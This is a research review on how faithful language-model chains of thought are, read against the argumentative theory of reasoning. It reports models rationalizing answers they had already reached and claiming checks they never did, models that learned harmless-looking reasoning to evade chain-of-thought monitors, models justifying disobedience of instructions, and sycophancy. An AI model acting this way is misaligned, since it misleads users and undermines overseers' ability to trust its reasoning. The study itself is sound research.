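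The researchers asked each question many times to check that this was not a one-off mistake. Gemini answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200, so it was right 99% and 37% of the time. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the gap in accuracy was at least 50 percentage points, the model generally leaned towards yes or towards no on that type of question, and the right answer to the question it got wrong more often went against that lean. The idea is that the model tends to answer no to questions of this form, and then finds an argument for no.

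Such pairs were fairly rare. Among 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04% (two pairs) when it could think before answering. The criteria are strict, and a model that leaned only slightly the wrong way would pass, so these rates are not estimates of all post-hoc reasoning. Still, the reasoning models did much better than most of the others. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful with a thinking limit of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024, because with the shorter limit it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, while with the longer one it made up reasons for yes or no.

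Swapping the order might also change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then lead to the answer in the normal way. In about half of the unfaithful pairs (a median of 52% across models), the model changed its facts but not its type of argument, for example by giving a film two different release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues take the selective changes as a sign of motivated reasoning, but a quirk of recall could be just as systematic. The pairs in which only the argument changed, as in the river example, are stronger evidence of motivated reasoning (a median of 18%). The researchers could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no inside the models before any reasoning began.

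Arcuschin and colleagues found a different fault in hard mathematics problems. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, saw that n = 1 works. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that after "careful examination" it had found no solutions for n of 2 or more. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the examination doesn't appear anywhere in its response. When the researchers showed such steps to the same model in a new conversation and asked pointed questions, it classified them as clearly illogical. Similarly, people in an experiment by Trouche and colleagues found flaws in their own arguments when they thought the arguments were someone else's.

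### Predicting the answer before the reasoning ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when a model arrives at its answer. They gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, four-option multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, which covers many subjects and mostly requires recall, and the rest from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in the chain of thought, the researchers estimated in three ways which answer the model would end up giving.

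One way was to use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that the model's network computes for each token. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe to predict the model's final answer, whether right or wrong, using chains cut off at random points so that it could make a prediction from any amount of text. Simple probes that used a single token's activations did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that combines the activations of all the text so far.

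They also used forced answering, in which they stopped the model partway through its reasoning and made it choose an option immediately. In addition, they used a monitor, a separate language model that read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the first model had settled on. The monitor stands in for a human reader because it has no access to the first model's activations.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, well before the monitor could. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe put more than 90% on one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

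They measured it by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the chain went on. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over a whole chain and the monitor's from 0.40 to 0.92. The rises are 0.10 and 0.52, so the gap is 0.42. The actual calculation uses the same idea but fits a curve and averages over many short stretches. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard science questions. The written steps and the activations therefore moved towards the answer at nearly the same rate on the science questions. Using forced answering instead of the probe gave similar results.

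The gap can be near zero even when the text doesn't reveal everything, because the measure compares rates of change. A probe that stayed ten points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The contrast between recall and science questions was weaker for GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227), so difficulty alone doesn't make a model's text keep up with its activations.

Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on answers later. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on the recall questions and became accurate only in the second half of the reasoning. The same question can therefore need substantial reasoning from one model and very little from another. On recall questions, stopping the full-sized model's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

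Reversals such as "wait" are a good test of whether a model's reasoning is for show, because a reversal with no change of mind behind it would be. Kou and colleagues found that models mostly pick up the word from text, but it could still mark a real change of mind. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label every step in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. On recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1. Reversals were 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others.

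Boppana and colleagues conclude that reversals express genuine uncertainty, and write in their summary that reversals occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief. Their figures support a weaker claim. A confident response of fifty steps would still contain one reversal on average, and a response outside the confident group need not contain a large shift, because the probe may have been moderately unsure throughout.

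The evidence that shifts in the probe's prediction and reversals in the text occur close together is mixed. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider shortly after a shift as at other times, but this did not hold on the science questions. In GPT-OSS, reversals tended to come before the shifts. Some individual cases are convincing, though. On a question about Python 3, the probe was about 90% confident in the answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. So some reversals accompany a change in the answer the model is going to give, but the wording alone is not enough to infer such a change.

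### What an early answer proves

A probe's success shows that a model's activations contain information about its eventual answer, but the model may not have settled on that answer yet. Similarly, someone who knows a friend's tastes can often predict what the friend will order in a restaurant, even if the friend still reads the menu before choosing. Forced answering is better evidence because the model itself gives the answer. However, it only shows which answer the model would give if it had to stop at that point, and the model might give a different one if the rest of its reasoning went badly.

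Researchers can test whether the early information matters by changing it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that had to decide whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then changed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite decision. This flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the models often rationalized the new decision in their chain of thought instead of resisting it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes similar effects on answers to questions. Changing the activations in the probe's direction flipped answers much more often than changing them in an unrelated direction, so the intervention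 probably did not merely confuse the model. The paper leaves open whether this direction represents a commitment to an answer or some other feature that affects it.

Models do not always settle on an answer early, though. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose whether to act or abstain, and found that probes predicted the decision poorly until the end of the reasoning. The probes were scored by the chance that they rank a random case of one decision above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, they still scored between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than predictions from the text alone. They reached 0.976 only at the end, when, as the paper notes, the activations may simply contain information copied from the reasoning the model has just written.

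Even when a model reaches its answer early, its later steps could serve different purposes. They could be for display, with no effect on the answer. They could check the answer, as a cashier does by counting the change a second time. The second count usually agrees with the first, but the cashier would correct the total if it didn't. Or they could justify the answer, selecting reasons because they support it. The probe would give the same result in all three cases as long as the answer didn't change.

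To distinguish display, checking and justification, researchers have to look at how the model responds to an error in its reasoning. If the reasoning is display, the answer stays the same. If it is checking, the model should catch the error or change its answer. If it is justification, the model should keep its conclusion and look for another way to support it, much as Gemini did with the river and the salt flat. The reasoning on the recall questions looks mostly like display, since stopping it early made so little difference. But the small loss of accuracy, and cases like the one about Python, suggest that some steps were checks that occasionally failed.

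Sometimes a model needs its chain of thought to reach its answer. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to work out from a series of trials which of four buttons was biased towards red. The eight models tested with and without extended reasoning lost 10.9 percentage points less through poor use of the evidence they had gathered when they reasoned at length. The written steps contributed to this improvement, though they may not accurately explain it.

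Post-hoc reasoning can also be faithful. If a model wrote "I already think it's B, so I'll check the other options", it would be reasoning after reaching a conclusion and reporting this correctly. DeepSeek-R1's mistake on "New World Order" was to write as though it hadn't found the answer yet. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adds some evidence that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning don't always occur together. Models were most likely to give the same answer with and without a chain of thought, a common sign of post-hoc reasoning, on questions where they had strong initial beliefs, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely where their beliefs were weak.

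### Do the steps explain the answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they work together. By this standard, a chain of thought that omits a hint that decided the answer is unfaithful, even if every step in it is true.

They also think the way models compute makes such failures likely. A language model processes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Models can also reach most answers in several ways, so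 a model that writes "144 = 12 × 12" on the way to the square root of 144 will still answer 12 if someone deletes that step.

Barez and colleagues think chains of thought are worth using because they can help users follow an answer and help developers spot bad behaviour, but they object to relying on them without further checks. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that involve chains of thought, they estimate that 21.7% depended on the text being a true account of the model's computation. This figure is rough because GPT-4o classified the papers, and its labels were within one level of the researchers' own, on a five-level scale, in 80% of cases.

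Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any explanation leaves things out, so omitting the hint doesn't prove that the rest is false. If models leave hints out for lack of space, they should sometimes mention them if given more attempts. Over 16 attempts, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of producing at least one chain that mentioned the professor.

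This is weaker than it sounds. If a model mentioned the hint 15% of the time, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 93% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁶), but a user who asked once would still usually not see it. Zaman and Srivastava point out that extra attempts hardly increased mentions of two other kinds of hint, and argue that random variation would have produced similar growth for all three. But random variation would produce little growth for a kind of hint the model almost never mentions. Also, only 36% of the mentions reported by the language model they used to detect them were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated some of their other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions didn't change.

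Their other argument is better. They measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written steps when the steps don't mention the hint. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives the hinted option a probability of 10% when it sees the plain question and the steps it wrote for that question. They add the hint but keep those steps, and the probability rises to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 points. Then they remove the hint but swap in the steps the model wrote under its influence. If the probability is now 35%, the effect through the steps is 25 points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, they found that the effect through the steps was above zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. So in many cases the steps influenced the answer instead of just justifying one that the hint had already fixed.

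This doesn't rule out rationalization. A hint might lead a model to write a one-sided case for option C, and reading that case might make the model more likely to choose C. The steps then help cause the answer, so Zaman and Srivastava are right that calling them post-hoc is misleading. But the steps are still a rationalization of the hint, and a reader would not learn from them why the model looked for reasons to choose C.

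Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They avoid hints because they think stronger models will increasingly ignore them, which would leave hint experiments with little to measure. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other language models then predicted the original model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without.

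Their score is the gain in accuracy from the explanation divided by the largest possible gain, which is one minus the accuracy without the explanation. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, even a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8%.

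A plausible explanation might help no matter who wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family. This suggests that models have some special access to how they decide, but explanations from another model that had seen only the question and the answer provided most of the benefit.

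Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, a car must either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6.0%, and most useful for predicting diabetes, with 42.8%.

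Mayne and colleagues measure something different from Barez and colleagues. An explanation can improve predictions without listing everything that caused the answer, and one that omits a decisive hint can still be a good guide on questions that contain no hint. Barez and colleagues have the better argument about a single answer, where the cause may be something the text doesn't mention. But the results of Mayne and colleagues show that the explanations are informative.

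### Are people any different?

People also give wrong accounts of their own decisions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what influenced them and offer a plausible story instead. A shopper might list a product's merits when something in the surroundings prompted the choice. In studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, the hemisphere that controls speech would explain actions the other had started, although it had no access to the real cause. Barez and colleagues mention both findings as parallels, but warn against concluding that models think like humans.

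They also consider whether it is unfair to demand more of models than of people, and give three reasons for demanding more. First, in important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often accept a chain of thought unchecked. Second, people don't normally learn to separate what they think from what they say, but training can teach models to do this. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that models penalized in training for suspicious reasoning learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving. Third, there are legal and moral limits on inspecting people's thoughts, but researchers may examine a model's activations freely.

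The second reason fits badly with Mercier and Sperber's theory, in which people have a strong incentive to give presentable reasons whether or not those reasons moved them. The first fits well, because in their account listeners check the reasons and speakers commit themselves to acting on similar ones later. Mayne and colleagues measure something close to whether models keep that sort of commitment, and find that they do so only in part. A person who claimed to oppose taking active measures and then swerved when the victims were men would have to explain the inconsistency to anyone who saw both decisions. A user who asks GPT-5.2 about one of the two cases sees only one decision and has no reason to doubt the principle.

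## Do models argue one-sidedly, and does disagreement improve their answers?

People tend to argue for their own side, miss flaws in their own arguments that they catch in a stranger's, and reach better answers when someone disagrees with them. Researchers have looked for the same patterns in language models, though few set out to test the argumentative theory. Finding these patterns in a model is not enough to show that the theory explains them, because the model could have the same habits as people for a different reason.

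### Errors in a model's own reply

Trouche and colleagues showed people their own arguments disguised as a stranger's, and many people then rejected them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, built a similar test for models. Tsui took a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

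The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 word problems with an error inserted into the working, and 448 problems with real mistakes from model-written solutions. Tsui's measure, the "blind spot", is one minus the ratio of a model's recovery rate for errors in its own reply to its rate for errors in the user's message. A model that recovers from 21% of the errors in its own reply and 60% of those in the user's message has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. The average over 14 ordinary open models was 64.5%. Two older commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

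This looks like the human result, but Trouche and colleagues asked people to evaluate the arguments, while Tsui didn't ask the models to evaluate anything. A model is expected to respond to a user's message, but it can end its own reply once it has given an answer, as the model did in the 1 + 1 example. Part of the gap may therefore come from when models stop writing. This doesn't explain all of it, because *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models, including reasoning models, often rate their own work more leniently than the same work without any sign that it is theirs.

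The models had not made the errors in the main test themselves. When Tsui put mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Tsui therefore treats 64.5% as a result of the controlled design, not as an estimate of how often models miss mistakes they could have fixed.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples developers use for fine-tuning. In most ordinary fine-tuning collections, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Fine-tuning a small model on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model cut it by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot,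 and a few did slightly better on errors in their own replies.

Mercier and Sperber think speakers save effort because listeners will do the checking. Tsui instead thinks models rarely correct themselves because the people who write and rate training examples prefer polished answers. Human writers do correct themselves, but they usually delete the mistake before anyone else reads the text. If Tsui is right, models lack the habit because their training text shows few corrections, not because they learned laziness from its writers.

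Tsui also compared the activations that the same error produced in a user's message and in the model's own reply. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's message made two small models correct errors in their own replies more often. The versions differed only in whose turn contained the error, so Tsui claims only that this position matters, not that the models recognise their own work.

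### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested more directly whether a model favours an answer because the model gave it. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let each model change its answer, either showing or hiding its first one. In some versions they also showed the model an answer attributed to another model with a stated accuracy. They made up this adviser, so they could set its accuracy to any level.

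Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see its first choice and in 13.1% when it could. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, the difference disappeared (31.3% hidden and 33.2% shown). The model wasn't just copying what it saw, because when the researchers replaced its answer to a question it always got right with a wrong one, it dropped the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases.

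This is better evidence of a bias towards one's own side than the blind spot is, because only the stated source of the answer changed. But the same models gave far too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds should fall to 4 × 30/70, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would take it to about 37%. When the adviser agreed, its confidence rose by about the right amount.

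Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made the models too deferential. In Mercier and Sperber's account, listeners who don't fully trust a speaker want reasons. The adviser gave Gemma no reasons, only an answer and an accuracy figure, and the model still deferred too much. It was not vigilant enough about other people's answers, even though it also favored its own too strongly.

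Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, seem to find the opposite, that models resist evidence against their earlier answers. They tested nine models on puzzles about invented things, such as "kitylus", so that the models couldn't answer from memory. A puzzle might establish that kitylus normally have some property, ask whether a particular kitylu has it, and then add that this one is an exception. They compared how often a model answered correctly when the new fact supported its previous answer and when the fact overturned it.

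In 17 of 19 comparisons, models did significantly worse when the new fact overturned their answer, though one of these gaps was under one percentage point. On one type of puzzle, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised that the new fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4% of such cases, but changed its answer in only 20.3%.

These gaps probably exaggerate the bias. A model that ignored every new fact and repeated its last answer would score 100% on the supporting facts and 0% on the others. The gap therefore measures failure to revise, which might come from favouring an earlier answer or from not knowing what follows from an exception. It also isn't clearly myside bias, because the models didn't have to look for reasons. Extended thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on the same type of puzzle from 67 points to one. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people,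 so we don't know whether people would find the same revisions hard.

The two studies are hard to reconcile because they used different models and tasks. Models may yield more readily to another party's opinion than to a fact stated in the problem, and training on approval might encourage this. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same evidence, once as a statement of fact and once as an adviser's view.

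### Looking for support

The studies so far concern whether models keep their answers, but Mercier and Sperber's claim is mostly about which reasons people look for. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* bears on that claim because it examined what models write when they already favour an answer. It took the probability a model gave each option before reasoning as the model's initial belief. On questions about everyday knowledge, when the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B had stronger initial beliefs, its rationales tended to be shorter, with more about the favoured answer and less about why the others were wrong.

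A one-sided arguer would write this way, but so would a teacher explaining an easy question. Why people don't keep milk in the oven, for example, needs little explanation. The result is a correlation, and a model may be confident because the other options are obviously wrong. A better test would raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer and check whether the reasons against it disappear from the rationale.

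*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a version of another of Wason's puzzles. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each one obeyed it. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will probably try 8, 10, 12, and will hear "yes" without learning that the guess is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because a "yes" would prove the guess wrong.

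Only six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement. They had proposed 1.79 tests that violated their guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among the others. Jhaveri and colleagues measured the same ratio over 80 games with various rules, and it was below one for every model. Models with higher ratios also tended to find more rules. Instructions that psychologists had designed to make people consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that write out their thinking.

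Thinking at length didn't make models test their guesses more critically. Qwen3-32B found the rule in 33% of games without thinking and 41% with it, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. So with thinking, it made better use of the answers it got but looked even less for evidence against its guess.

Models therefore behave much like Wason's participants, but this is weak support for the argumentative theory. Trying examples that fit a guess is often sensible, and Mercier and Sperber don't count every search for confirmation as bias. Such a test can also refute the guess if the real rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, though the rules they used were mostly broad. The task also doesn't involve persuading anyone.

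### An audience that approves

Training on human approval rewards whatever satisfies the raters, so it can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. The risk is greatest when raters can't check the answer. A rater who can't run a program or follow a long proof has to go by how clear and confident the explanation seems.

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) notes that models trained on human feedback often agree with users' false beliefs. It also describes model judges that favour longer and more confident answers, so using models as raters wouldn't remove the problem. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that trained models can come to write plausible justifications for going against their instructions.

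A model that flatters its user argues for what the user already thinks, which is not quite myside bias, the tendency to favor one's own view. Flattery also removes the disagreement that makes argument useful, so the user may just become more sure of an opinion, like someone in a group that already agrees.

Researchers could measure this effect by having people judge a model's answers, without an answer key, before and after the model is trained on human approval. Suppose training raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 52%, and the share people accepted as correct from 60% to 75%. The model would then have become much more persuasive but only slightly more accurate.

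### A conversation inside one chain of thought

A model might supply the disagreement itself. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) cite Mercier and Sperber and propose that reasoning models do well partly because their chains of thought imitate a conversation between people with different views. They collected answers to 8,262 problems, including logic, mathematics and graduate-level science. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

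Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each chain of thought and counted four behaviours: asking and answering a question, shifting to another point of view, setting points of view against each other, and reconciling them. Longer texts have more room for these, so the researchers adjusted for length. On the same problems, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer a question, 21.3 points more likely to shift its point of view, and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile views. The increases for QwQ-32B were larger.

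Open conflict between views matters most for the argumentative theory. It rose by 29.3 points in QwQ-32B, but Kim and colleagues don't list it among DeepSeek-R1's significant increases. But DeepSeek-R1 expressed negative reactions such as disagreement 16.2 points more often than DeepSeek-V3. When rewriting a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, for example, DeepSeek-R1 objected that one of its drafts added "deep-seated", which wasn't in the original. DeepSeek-V3 offered suggestions without objecting to any of them.

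To test whether such behaviour helps, Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realization, such as "Oh!", and that appears mostly in conversation. They strengthened this feature in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Over 1,024 problems, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

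This shows that the surprise feature affects accuracy, but not that conversation does. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy only about four points more than strengthening random features of other kinds, so most of the gain came from something particular to the surprise feature. Strengthening that feature also made the model check its results against the target far more often, which is very useful in a game where most attempts fail. The feature isn't necessarily conversational, since people also say "oh" when they notice a mistake on their own.

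Kim and colleagues also trained a small pretrained model on Countdown, basing 90% of the reward on a correct answer and 10% on the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Although the reward didn't depend on its reasoning, the model increasingly asked itself questions and set ideas against each other. It shifted between points of view more often until about step 160 of 250, and then less often as it found answers with fewer attempts. It reconciled opposing ideas hardly any more often as training went on.

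This need not conflict with the finding of Kou and colleagues that rewarding correct answers rarely makes a model start writing "wait", because they counted uses of that word, while Kim and colleagues counted behaviour that can occur without it. Countdown also requires trial and error, which may be the only reason a model learns to write "no luck, maybe try negative numbers".

In the experiment that relies least on a judge's interpretation, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then rewarded both copies for accuracy. At step 40, the copy trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the problems and the copy trained on monologues solved 28%. With a second small model, the figures at step 150 were 40% and 18%. Dialogue evidently helped these models learn, at least on this game. But the monologue that the paper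 quotes goes straight from each step to the next, so the advantage might come from seeing attempts fail rather than from having two speakers. Training a model on monologues in which the writer makes mistakes and recovers would help show which explanation is right.

### Can a model judge whether a text is a conversation?

Much of this evidence depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identifying behaviours in the chains of thought. Kim and colleagues compared its counts with those of a human rater, using a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement. Scores for the four behaviours ranged from 0.63 for asking and answering questions to 0.86 for conflict between views. Agreement with another model, GPT-5.2, was higher, at 0.80 to 0.91. These scores are respectable, but the human comparison is stronger evidence because two language models may agree partly because they were trained on similar text.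 Asking and answering questions, the behaviour with the lowest human agreement, also increased the most.

A more serious difficulty is that the judge was instructed to count "Let's try X", followed by a result, as a question and an answer, and "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives. People write things like this when they work through a hard problem alone, so a judge could follow the instructions correctly and still find a conversation in one person's notes.

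The researchers also had the judge count the separate voices in a text. They tested this on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its counts correlated closely with the real numbers of speakers (0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show that the judge would find one voice where there was only one. Asking it to count the voices in diaries or a mathematician's rough work would be a simple check.

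If the conversational form does help, that weakens Mercier and Sperber's argument that people's inner dialogue must be a trace of reasoning's social origin. Kim and colleagues' model became more conversational although its training didn't reward this, which fits Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran's view that dialogue can serve private thought. Mercier and Sperber could answer that the model was reusing patterns from the many human conversations in its earlier training text. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a model whose earlier training text contained very little dialogue to settle this.

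### Debates between separate models

A weakness of disagreement inside one chain of thought is that the same model writes both sides. Developers can instead have several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. Yilun Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that such debates improve factual accuracy and reasoning.

Later results have been inconsistent, and small changes to the setup of a debate can produce very different outcomes, according to Pecher (2026). Pecher's master's dissertation at the University of Bath, *Social Reasoning in Machines*, tests the argumentative theory on debates between models. Pecher thinks the results are inconsistent because most researchers use large, identical models and encourage them to cooperate, which removes the disagreement the theory relies on. Pecher reports that debates between suitably different models significantly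 improved scores on sets of questions, even when the models did poorly alone. Pecher also claims strong evidence that the gain comes from the mechanisms Mercier and Sperber describe, such as lazy production of arguments and vigilant evaluation of them.

The dissertation presents this as evidence that the advantage of reasoning together may be general rather than a quirk of human evolution. Even if that's true, it wouldn't confirm the evolutionary part of the theory, because a debate can work well whatever the reason its members came to argue as they do. Pecher also describes human bias as a trait that improves the reasoning of groups, while Mercier and Sperber insist that natural selection favoured reasoning because it benefited individuals.

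To test whether debate improves answers, researchers should compare it with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers, as well as with a single answer. For example, a debate in which three models each answer three times should be compared with a vote over nine answers. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and its errors are independent across answers. The majority of nine answers will be right about 73% of the time, without any debate. A debate that scored 70% would beat a single answer but do worse than the vote.

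Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps them less than this calculation suggests. Voting helps more among different models because they make different mistakes. Since diversity improves voting as well as debate, Pecher's argument depends on comparing debate with a vote among the same diverse models.

Voting fails when most voters are wrong. If each answer is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right about 27% of the time. Argument could help in these cases by letting a minority with a good reason persuade the rest. People can do this. If five people each had a 10% chance of solving the four-card puzzle, a majority vote would be right less than 1% of the time, yet most groups in one study solved it after talking. The most informative measure of a debate between models is therefore how often it reaches the right answer when most of the models began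 with a wrong one. Researchers should compare this with how often a mistaken minority talks the others out of the right answer.

Even if a debate between models gives better answers than a vote, the arguments might not be the cause. Kumaran and colleagues' models changed their answers when an adviser gave no reasons, and models in a debate might do the same. Researchers could test this by running the debate again with models sharing only their answers, and a third time with deliberately bad reasons. If the models change their answers equally often in all three versions, the reasons have no effect. If good reasons change their answers and bad ones don't, the models are behaving like the listeners in Mercier and Sperber's theory.

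### What would show the same mechanism

Even if models judge other people's arguments fairly, that would match only half of the theory. The other half is that speakers are one-sided and lazy because someone else will check their arguments, and none of the experiments on models tests this. Models might instead be one-sided because they were trained on polished examples, because they tend to continue whatever text is already there, or because they imitate writers who had their own reasons for leaving out the other side.

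Researchers would get a better test by changing how models are trained than by telling a model that a critic will read its argument, because the model might just imitate what people write when they expect criticism. They could start with copies of the same pretrained model, reward some only for correct answers, and train the others in pairs. In each pair, the speaker would earn a reward when the listener accepts its conclusion, and the listener would earn one only for accepting true conclusions and rejecting false ones.

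Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that the speakers in these pairs will learn to offer the first adequate reason for their own side and improve it only after an objection, while the listeners become demanding. Copies rewarded only for correct answers should not develop this division of labour. If they do, or if it exists before training, it has another source. If it appears only in the pairs, the pressures that Mercier and Sperber describe are enough to produce it, though that wouldn't prove the same pressures produced it in humans.

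## Is justifying a conclusion already reached a kind of inference?

Someone who defends a long-held opinion is reasoning, in Mercier and Sperber's sense. But an inference has to produce something new, and this person already held the opinion. So either defending it involves no inference, or the person infers something other than the opinion.

Philosophers have their own dispute about what inference is, and the three solvers of the bat-and-ball puzzle are good test cases for it. A worked out the answer of 5 cents by algebra. B felt that the answer was 10 cents, then found a sum to match. C accepted 5 cents on a friend's word and wrote the algebra afterwards.

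### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. Knowing that if it rained, the streets are wet, they conclude that the streets are wet. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, asks what makes this an inference and not just a series of thoughts. It isn't enough that one thought causes another. Boghossian imagines a habitually depressed man for whom the thought that he is having fun always causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, though he doesn't infer the second from the first.

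According to Boghossian, the man doesn't take his own fun to support the claim about suffering. Boghossian's taking condition therefore requires anyone who infers to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. The premises don't actually have to support it, since people also infer badly.

Boghossian's main argument for the condition is that inferring is something people do to find out what their other beliefs support. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) connects this with responsibility. A person who infers bases the new belief on the premises. That basis can be good or bad, and other people can hold the person responsible for it. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody holds us responsible for it in the same way, because we don't control it directly.

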